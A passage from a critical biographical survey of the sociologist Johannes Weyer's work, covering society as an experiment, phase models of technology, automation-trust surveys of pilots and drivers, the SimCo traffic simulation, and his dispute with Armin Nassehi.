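Some of the cases easily meet Krohn and Weyer's definition. Between 1963 and 1965, researchers paid by the US Atomic Energy Commission studied how radioactive iodine moves from air to grass, cows and milk. In Idaho they exposed people to the iodine through the air over a contaminated pasture or through milk from cows that had grazed on it, and they changed the design from one test to the next.

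The crash of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 in January 1989 is harder to fit into the idea of society as a laboratory. One engine was on fire, and the pilots shut down the other. Krohn and Weyer interpret the aircraft's ordinary operation as an implicit experiment on its engines' reliability and on emergency procedures. For the crash, they relied on press reports from the same month, which blamed a wrongly wired fire warning. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found in 1990 that the wiring had been correct and that the pilots had misjudged which engine was failing. It traced the engine failure to a fan blade broken by a vibration that arose only in flight, at high power and altitude. The makers had tested this more powerful version of the engine only on the ground.

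Krohn and Weyer therefore had the details wrong. The true cause supports their thesis better than the one they gave, but it does not show that anyone was experimenting. Krohn and Weyer themselves supplied the hypotheses in this case, after the event. The British sociologist Brian Wynne had already objected in 1988 that in such cases nobody states the hypotheses or even recognises them, so nobody can learn from the result. Krohn and Weyer answered that most of their cases did have a research design, which is true of Idaho but doubtful for the Boeing. Wynne's conclusion is also too strong, because engineers learned from the crash and modified the engine, even though nobody had planned a test.

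### Responsibility and consent

When a complex system fails, its makers and operators often blame human error. The US Navy did so after the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending. Krohn and Weyer object that a badly designed link between people and machine is also a human error, made by designers who do not know how a crew behaves in battle. Researchers should include such behaviour in their models as part of the system.

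This is one of their most useful conclusions, although they overstate the evidence from Aegis. They count the 1987 attack on the frigate USS *Stark*, in which 37 sailors died, among the system's failures, but their own footnote shows that the *Stark* carried a different, less advanced system.

Krohn and Weyer also conclude that a ban on unlawful research would not solve the problem, because whole branches of science would have to close if scientists could never affect society. They argue that responsibility therefore has to be redistributed, and that people will increasingly have to negotiate the conditions of experiments on them. They expressly leave open which laws or institutions this would require, and they do not discuss who would have to agree or what should happen to those who refuse. A patient can decline to join a drug trial, but somebody who lives next to a chemical plant can only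 move away, even if a parliamentary vote has given the plant a legal basis.

Krohn and Weyer continued the work with Ralf Herbold. *Technikentwicklung als soziales Experiment* ("technology development as a social experiment"; Herbold, Krohn and Weyer 1991) applied the idea to technology development. In an unpublished 1992 paper, the three discussed waste disposal and what they called "open planning", in which the people who will use or live near a technology join the negotiations before the plan is final. This comes closer to a procedure for consent, though it still gives nobody a veto.

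Krohn later changed the idea of experiment. In the 1994 version, the laboratory remains the best place for an experiment, and researchers who leave it lose control. In *Society as experiment*, Gross and Krohn (2005) looked for a notion of experiment that does not take the laboratory as its model, and found one among the sociologists of Chicago around 1900. Albion Small, the first professor of sociology there, wrote that laboratory scientists can arrange their own experiments while social scientists mostly "have our experiments arranged for us". He also wrote that all life is experimentation, an idea Gross and Krohn consider too broad to be useful.

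Gross and Krohn prefer the practice of Hull House, a settlement founded in a poor part of Chicago in 1889, where educated residents lived among their neighbours and tried to improve local life. Jane Addams, its best-known founder, used the word "experiment" for many of its projects, including a trial of different soft drinks as substitutes for alcohol. The residents planned each project, watched how it went and adjusted it. They expected some uncertainty and did not try to eliminate it in advance. Gross and Krohn see everyone involved as a participant in the experiment, including the sociologist, who shares observations so that the next attempt may go better.

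This answers the question of consent for a soft drink, because anyone who prefers beer can order it. It is a much weaker answer for the farmers exposed to Agent Orange. Even at Hull House the participants were not equals, because the original idea was for university men to move into the neighbourhood to inform and influence its residents. Addams later objected to the phrase "sociological laboratory", and Gross and Krohn acknowledge that their approach carries a danger of technocratic control.

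Other researchers have long used the idea without Weyer. In *Realexperimente*, Groß, Hoffmann-Riem and Krohn applied it to ecological projects on three continents, including the restoration of Lake Sempach in Switzerland. After a workshop in Karlsruhe in February 2014, Böschen, Groß and Krohn reported in *Grenzenloses Experimentieren?* ("experimenting without limits?") that experimenting was now "in" and that there were plans for *Reallabore*, or real-world laboratories.

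### Three phases of a technology

Weyer meanwhile returned to the actor networks of his space studies and asked whether other technologies develop in the same way. With Ulrich Kirchner, Lars Riedl and Johannes Schmidt he produced *Technik, die Gesellschaft schafft* (1997), a book on how technology originates in social networks. The title can mean "technology that society creates" or "technology that creates society". Weyer, Schmidt and Kirchner summarise the model in their paper *Technikgenese in partizipativen Prozessen* ("the genesis of technology in participatory processes"). They divide the development of a technology into emergence, stabilisation and establishment, and argue that a different network supports it in each phase.

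In the first phase, outsiders combine existing things in a new way. They meet informally, come and go, and can promise one another little. The personal computer began like this, among hobbyists such as those in the Homebrew Computer Club in California. Steve Wozniak could not afford an Intel microprocessor, but in 1976 he found a special offer from another maker at a computer fair and built the first Apple prototype with it. Governments can hardly plan for such accidents. The hobbyists leave behind a "socio-technical core", a general idea of what the thing is and whom it is for, which guides later designers without dictating their choices. For the personal computer, one might describe it as a small machine built around a microprocessor and belonging to one person.

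Prototypes cost money long before they earn any, so the second phase depends on a small group of partners with resources. As in the space studies, the partners need not share an aim. Weyer and colleagues give the 1932 agreement between Wernher von Braun's group and the German army as an example. For Apple, the decisive partner was Mike Markkula, a former Intel manager who invested in the company in 1977, the year of the Apple II. The partners then close the network. They stop debating alternatives and can rely on one another, which lets them concentrate on a few key problems and progress quickly. They also stop listening to outsiders and often have little idea who will buy the result.

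Weyer and colleagues argue that before a finished product can spread, somebody must create uses and demand for it, and that this often takes a new and wider network. Economists usually call this step diffusion, as if the product only had to spread. The makers of the Airbus, for example, drew in the airlines. The spreadsheet program VisiCalc gave offices a reason to buy a personal computer in 1979. IBM entered the market in 1981 with a machine made largely from other companies' parts, and competitors soon copied it. Within a few years neither Apple nor IBM could decide how personal computers would develop.

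Weyer and colleagues call this state "decontextualisation", meaning that the technology now works for people who know nothing of the network that built it. An innovation that never reaches this state is "incomplete". The core survives from one phase to the next, but the developers have to win new partners each time, and they may fail.

The Transrapid, a German magnetic levitation train, failed although the federal states and the railway joined its network in the third phase, as the model would recommend. The federal government gave up the planned line from Hamburg to Berlin in 2000, and the Munich airport line was cancelled in 2008. A short line in Shanghai is the only one in commercial service. In the model's terms, the wider network did not close. This is true, but it explains little unless one can tell whether a network is closing before the outcome is known. Rising costs explain the two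 cancellations at least as well.

### The dispute over early decisions

Weyer and colleagues directed the model against a rival school at the Social Science Research Center in Berlin (WZB), where Meinolf Dierkes and Andreas Knie studied the origins of technologies. That school held that people make the key decisions early and that these decisions irreversibly shape everything that follows. Weyer and colleagues replied that people settle the form of a technology several times, with different partners and different uses in mind.

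The history of the personal computer supports Weyer on this point. Wozniak's early choice of a cheap chip had large consequences for Apple, but IBM chose an Intel processor five years later and most of the industry followed IBM. Car engines fit the Berlin view better. The Wankel engine, which Knie wrote about, was a rotary design that worked and went on sale, but almost all manufacturers kept using the piston engines they had used since the nineteenth century. The two sides are also closer than the dispute suggests, since Weyer and colleagues agree that the first phase sets the direction and that its core persists.

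The difference matters more for policy. If everything important happens early, people who want to change a technology have to intervene at the start, when hardly anyone knows it exists. Weyer and colleagues thought the German state had concentrated too much on turning inventions into prototypes, and saw nuclear power and spaceflight as its great failures. They wanted it to start from the third phase, with a social problem and the people affected by it, and suggested converting a medium-sized town to renewable energy as a pilot project. The state would negotiate as one player among several, since in their view no authority can simply set goals for the others.

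Two difficulties remain. The first is that by the third phase, companies have already spent their money and formed their alliances, which is when Gill thought technology assessment comes too late. The second is that participation requires networks to stay open, although they make progress by closing. Weyer and colleagues acknowledge this second difficulty, writing that closing a wide network with contradictory interests is no trivial matter and that an alternative network will succeed only if it manages to close too.

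### From the model to the textbook

In 2000 Weyer edited *Soziale Netzwerke*, a volume on the concepts and methods of network research across the social sciences. Many network researchers map who is connected to whom and calculate who is central. Weyer's own concept of an actor network is narrower, since it requires more than a connection.

Weyer's textbook *Techniksoziologie* (2008) appeared in a series of basic texts for sociologists. According to its subtitle, it covers the genesis, design and steering of socio-technical systems. Design and steering are harder to reconcile than the subtitle suggests, because Weyer, Schmidt and Kirchner had insisted that people design technology by negotiating in networks and that nobody steers it from above. If they are right, "steering" has to mean something weaker, such as changing who takes part or what they stand to gain.

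Weyer kept working on the phases, and TU Dortmund's *Neuste Veröffentlichungen* dates his chapter on phase models in the *Handbuch Innovationsforschung* (a handbook of innovation research) to 2020. By then there were strong alternatives to the idea of orderly phases. The American management researcher Andrew Van de Ven and his colleagues had followed innovations as they happened and described something more like a firework, in which one idea sets off many others at once and most of them burn out. Weyer's phases look tidier partly because he reconstructed them afterwards from technologies that had become famous. He and his co-authors called them a rough ideal type from the beginning, so a disorderly case does not refute them. But disorder makes the phases harder to use while a technology is still developing, when the people involved cannot be sure which phase they are in.

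## Surveys, experiments and computer simulations at the Dortmund chair

Weyer had worked out his phases of technology from completed cases, which he came to see as a limitation of his method. In Research Outreach's *Real-time societies* (2020), a magazine feature on his group, he explained that he had mostly relied on case studies, which meant "looking into the past". In the early 2000s he became aware of agent-based modelling, which he saw as a way to forecast. In this method, researchers give many simulated individuals rules for making decisions and observe what happens when they all act at once. He was still asking how anyone can direct a complex system into a desirable future, a question he had debated in the 1980s in relation to nuclear power.

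The chair Weyer held from 2002 to 2022 had two main subjects. TU Dortmund describes them as the interaction of people and machines in highly automated systems, and the control of complex systems in energy and transport, including the change to sustainable ones. Weyer's group studied human-machine interaction mainly through surveys and the control of complex systems mainly through simulation. The senior professorship and the research area that replaced his department in 2022 both belong to the Department of Social Sciences, which the university founded in 2020.

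### Pilots, drivers and the feeling of control

In 2011 Weyer and his colleague Robin Fink published an article on how autonomous technology challenges sociological theories of action, which traditionally treat only people as actors. If an autopilot makes decisions, pilots may regard it as a partner. Weyer surveyed pilots on whether they did and whether they trusted the partnership, and reported the survey in *Can pilots still fly?* (2015) and the journal article *Confidence in hybrid collaboration* (2016). "Hybrid" refers to the mixture of human and technical decision-makers in the cockpit.

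The pilots' confidence was rather high and depended mostly on how far they saw people and automation as equals, and on how they thought their skills and the division of roles had changed. Complexity did not undermine confidence, as Weyer had expected it to, and the pilots rated it as only average. Airbus and Boeing pilots also differed much less than he had assumed, even though Airbus's flight computers normally stop a pilot from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing's let the pilot push past them. Regional-jet pilots did stand out, and Weyer suspects this is because their short flights give them more opportunities to work with the automation.

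The survey cannot answer the question in the first paper's title, because a pilot who trusts the automation may fly well by hand or may have lost the skill without noticing. The link between pilots' confidence and their view of the system as an equal is also hard to interpret, since pilots may be more willing to call the system an equal because they already trust it.

In 2015, Weyer, Fink and Fabian Adelt also studied the "loss-of-control thesis", the idea that drivers lose control as smart cars take over more of their work. Schlüter, Hellmann and Weyer (2021) asked in *Identifikation von Fahrertypen im Kontext des automatisierten Fahrens* whether different kinds of driver want different things from automation. In January 2019 they commissioned an online survey of licensed drivers in Germany and obtained 1,420 usable responses. The questions covered driving habits, enthusiasm for technology,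 trust in self-driving cars, and ideas about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front.

A statistical procedure that groups similar answers produced three types of roughly equal size. The "optimistic" drivers (36 per cent) described themselves as careful and trusted automation most. The "overwhelmed" (31 per cent) said they were just as careful but disliked driving more and trusted automation little, scoring 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 3.3 for the optimists. The "self-assured" (33 per cent) admitted to riskier and more aggressive driving, and their trust fell between that of the other two groups. The differences in attitude are partly a result of the method, because trust in automation was one of the criteria the researchers used to sort people.

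The team then had 36 people drive in a simulator for 20 minutes. Afterwards, the participants went through scenarios such as snow, fog and night driving, in which they had to use, monitor or override cruise control and a lane-keeping assistant. The overwhelmed drivers reported the most stress, and their intention to use such systems fell from 2.2 before the drive to 1.7 after it. Schlüter and colleagues suggest that these drivers might prefer more automation, so that they would no longer have to supervise it. Only five of the 36 participants were of this type, though. Another 23 were optimists, who are easier to recruit for such studies, and the average age in each group was 22 or 23.

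The researchers were right not to run significance tests on such small groups, but they read the averages less carefully. They write that the overwhelmed found the assistance clearly less useful than both other types did, but in their table the self-assured rated it lower. They also conclude that the types behave differently in realistic traffic, although the only simulator results they report are participants' ratings.

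Drivers' own ratings are useful for some purposes. Only drivers can say whether they feel that a system takes control away from them, and those who do may switch it off or refuse to buy it. But feeling in control is different from being able to take control, and a driver who rates an automated car highly for trust might still be slow to take over when it malfunctions. Researchers have to measure that ability. Traffic psychologists at TU Dresden (2022) and the testing company DEKRA did so, and found that people were only partly able to take over quickly and safely after a malfunction.

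The Dortmund group also published surveys on related subjects. TU Dortmund lists a 2019 study of trust in mobile apps by Kay Cepera, Weyer and Julius Konrad, and another from that year by Schlüter and Weyer on whether carsharing makes people more willing to accept electric cars.

### A simulated city

The group's best-known simulator is SimCo. Adelt, Weyer and colleagues used it in *Simulation of the Governance of Complex Systems (SimCo)* (2018) to model traffic in a medium-sized German town. They built a network of 600 places and 1,311 one-way connections, with proportions taken from Dortmund's planning data. The simulated travellers, called agents, each have a list of errands, such as kindergarten, work, shopping and home.

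At every stop an agent decides where to go next and by what means: car, bicycle or public transport. With two possible next stops and two available vehicles, it has four options. For each option the program multiplies the value the agent places on an outcome, such as a fast or cheap journey, by the probability that the option will achieve it, and adds up the results:

SEU = p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + … + pₙUₙ

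SEU stands for subjective expected utility, p for the probabilities and U for the values. The agent chooses the option with the highest SEU, or sometimes one that comes close. The probabilities change with the traffic and the agent's money, so the same agent may cycle one day and drive the next. When a vehicle wears out, the agent usually replaces it with the type it has used most, but one time in five it tries something new.

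The values came from a survey of 506 people, whom the researchers divided into five types, such as "ecos", "penny-pinchers" and "convenient" travellers. At first, far too many agents cycled, because the survey ratings favoured the bicycle. Respondents gave it 8.9 out of 10 for cheapness and 9.3 for being eco-friendly, compared with 3.0 and 2.0 for the car. In a rough calculation that multiplies each type's preferences by its members' likely ratings of each vehicle, based on the survey's averages, the bicycle scores higher than the car for four of the five types, even the "pragmatists", who care most about speed. Only the convenient travellers, a tenth of the respondents, would drive.

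The survey had attracted too many environmentally minded people, and Adelt and colleagues also suspected that habits guide people's daily travel more than their stated values do. They raised the share of convenient travellers to a third and gave agents "hidden preferences" for particular vehicles to represent habit. These changes were sensible, and they are the clearest evidence in the group's own work of how far survey answers can depart from behaviour. But the model resembles real traffic partly because the researchers adjusted it to do so. Even after the changes, agents without any outside control used bicycles about five times as much as public transport, which is not typical of Dortmund.

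The experiments compared four ways of managing the town's traffic. Under self-coordination, nobody intervenes. Under soft control, the price of driving on a road rises step by step once traffic or pollution there reaches 60 per cent of a set limit. Under strong control, the program bans cars from the road at 80 per cent of the limit. A mixed version uses both measures. The price increases and bans end when the values fall again.

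| Control | Car use | Bicycle use | Public transport use | Long-term emissions, % of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (self-coordination) | 62% | 32% | 6% | 33 |
| Soft (tolls) | 37% | 46% | 16% | 25 |
| Strong (bans) | 52% | 41% | 6% | 29 |
| Soft and strong | 39% | 50% | 11% | 25 |

Adelt and colleagues concluded that soft control may be the best strategy. *Governance of complex systems* (Adelt, Weyer and Fink, 2014) had reported similar findings from an earlier experiment with a different simulator. In that experiment, agents went back to their cars after a ban ended, whereas tolls seemed to have a lasting effect.

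Tolls had a lasting effect largely because they removed drivers from the simulation, which makes the result less encouraging. Individual agents in SimCo cannot learn. When an agent runs out of money, the program replaces it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. Under tolls, agents who kept driving went bankrupt, and after about 1,000 time steps, roughly a week of simulated time, the make-up of the population changed abruptly. In a real town, people who can no longer afford to drive still live there and need to get to work. Adelt and colleagues admit that social acceptance might be a problem, but this understates the difficulty.

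The comparison also favours tolls because they start at 60 per cent of the limit, while bans start only at 80. A fair test would vary both thresholds, and the researchers call for such tests. *The “SimCo” Simulator as a TA Tool*, another paper, which presents the simulator as a tool for technology assessment, describes a combination of soft and strong measures as promising. That fits the table, where the mixed version produced the most cycling and about the same emissions as tolls alone. The runs support the claim that intervention can change traffic in this model, but not a general rule that incentives work better than bans.

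SimCo has no fixed subject by design, so a connection can stand for a road or a power line. In 2020 Sebastian Hoffmann, Adelt and Weyer published a model of how consumers behave in smart grids, where electricity use can respond to the current supply. They used the sociologist Clemens Kroneberg's model of frame selection, in which people first interpret a situation and then either follow a routine or think the choice through. Kroneberg's model suits electricity use well because few people make calculations before turning on a washing machine. It also handles habit in a more principled way than SimCo's hidden preferences do.

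### The real-time society

Weyer presented his wider view of digital technology to general readers in *Die Echtzeitgesellschaft* ("The real-time society: how smart technology controls our lives", 2019). He argues that digital devices record what people do as they do it, so that planning and acting now happen almost together instead of one after the other. Drivers, for example, used to plan a route on a map before setting off. Now a navigation service collects the positions of many drivers, works out where a jam is forming and advises each of them while they drive.

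Weyer calls this "guided self-steering". A central controller influences the conditions under which people decide, but they can still ignore its advice. According to Research Outreach, his group observed that people with local knowledge can make their own choices, while others may come to depend on the system. In the feature, he asks whether autonomous systems and "stubborn algorithms" will govern society and finally get out of control. His group answers that such steering works only if all the partners are trustworthy, the law protects people from fraud and other abuse, and the state sets the boundaries.

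In *Das Virus der Systemtheorie* (2021), a working paper containing two essays, Weyer argues that digitalisation makes society harder to manage, because it gives people more options and removes the spare time between planning and acting in which they could deal with surprises. His logistics report had raised a similar worry about companies that hold too little stock to absorb a fault. But he adds that digitalisation also makes it possible to forecast a traffic jam and divert drivers before they reach it. He leaves open whether society will find the right balance.

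He is more definite about autonomous technology, writing that spam filters, emergency brakes in cars and autopilots make decisions in a way that used to be reserved for humans. As evidence that people respond to machines socially, he cites a laboratory experiment in which participants lied to a robot called BERT to spare its feelings. The experiment is evidence about people's behaviour, but it does not show that BERT decided anything. His practical conclusions, which do not depend on the experiment, are that drivers of highly automated cars will need regular training, as pilots do, and that the cars will have to be able to interpret pedestrians' glances and gestures. He also argues that machine learning can find patterns in data that are still changing, and so can help people look ahead as well as back. He discussed artificial intelligence in everyday life in a German radio interview in February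 2023.

### The quarrel with Armin Nassehi

Weyer developed part of this argument against the Munich sociologist Armin Nassehi. In *Muster* ("patterns", 2019), Nassehi claims that modern society was in a sense already digital before digital technology existed. The review *Theorie der digitalen Gesellschaft* explains that he asks what problem digitalisation solves, while many others look at the disruption it causes. He argues that nineteenth-century statisticians were already finding regularities in large data sets, and that computers continue this work.

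Weyer replied with a two-page review, *Muster ohne Wert* (2020). The title is an old German postal term for a commercial sample with no value, and in the subtitle he accuses Nassehi of "inconsequential reasoning". In his longer essay, Weyer accepts the historical parallel but calls it half the truth. Old statistics describe a past state, while an algorithm working on live data can describe the present one and forecast the next. This difference matters for intervention. Planners can use last year's traffic count to justify a new road, but they need live data to direct drivers around this morning's jam. Nassehi could answer that he was explaining why society wants such patterns, a question that Weyer hardly discusses.

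Weyer also objects that Nassehi moves between society as a whole and the single individual, skipping the families, firms and socio-technical systems in between. His example is the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. According to Weyer, Nassehi concluded that the on-board computer had done everything right, but with faulty data. Weyer points to investigations that found failures in management, certification, pilot training and the design of the link between crew and machine. Nassehi's statement may be correct about the software in a narrow sense, since it worked as designed. But Weyer has the better argument here, because the designers had let the software push the nose down on the reading of a single sensor, and understanding why requires looking at Boeing and its regulators.

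He goes further in the other essay, written during the Covid-19 pandemic. Nassehi works in the tradition of Niklas Luhmann, whose systems theory holds that politics, the economy and science each follow their own logic and cannot be steered from outside. Weyer asks how governments could have imposed a lockdown if this were true. He quotes Rudolf Stichweh, another systems theorist, who conceded that politics had temporarily suspended this separation. A defender of Luhmann could still reply that a government can close shops by law but cannot determine how the economy reacts.

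Weyer thinks sociologists should have offered simulations that could predict, for instance, whether closing schools would reduce infections. He complains that they left this to physicists and virologists, and that Nassehi, who sat on North Rhine-Westphalia's expert council on the pandemic, had no such models to rely on. But he admits that even the sociologists he approves of had no comprehensive model. Such predictions would probably have been hard to make, judging by SimCo, whose main result depended on a rule for replacing bankrupt agents.

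Nassehi does not seem to have replied in print. Weyer writes that *FAZ*, *Spiegel*, *Zeit* and several sociological journals declined his essays, and that he inferred that editors did not want to offend their regular authors or readers. Only his account is public. He contrasts this with 1984, noting with some satisfaction that the bulletin of the German Sociological Association printed his attack on the discipline although he was unknown and had only recently received his doctorate. The sociologist Hans Paul Bahrdt rebuked him for it at a conference.

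### Sustainable mobility since 2022

As senior professor, Weyer has concentrated on how people travel and what might persuade them to travel differently. In 2023 he published an article with Adelt and Marlon Philipp on using models to assess transport policies in advance. In March 2025 he published *Nachhaltig mobil* ("sustainably mobile"), an edited book with the results of InnaMoRuhr, the Ruhr region project that had ended two years earlier. According to TU Dortmund, his team was inviting people in North Rhine-Westphalia to join a survey for another project, ATMo², in July 2025.

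His largest current subject is NeMo.bil, a project in which companies and researchers are developing small automated electric cabs that can travel in convoy. The system is meant to improve transport in rural areas, where full-size buses often carry few passengers. An early prototype, shown in January 2024 at a test site in Penzing, Bavaria, was about the size of a golf cart and had four seats facing each other. In April 2024, Weyer, Adelt and their partners discussed a possible service with the town and the municipal utility of Menden, in the Sauerland region. The project won a German Mobility Award in October 2024, tested its cabs at Paderborn airport in April 2025 and demonstrated convoy driving in July.

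These trials test whether the vehicles work, while Weyer's field is closer to the question of whether people in places like Menden would use one instead of their own cars. The senior professorship announced his attendance at a conference on smart systems in November 2025 under the heading "Acceptance of new mobility". Members of his team have also begun testing autonomous shuttles in Darmstadt, as part of a working group that studies self-driving public transport.
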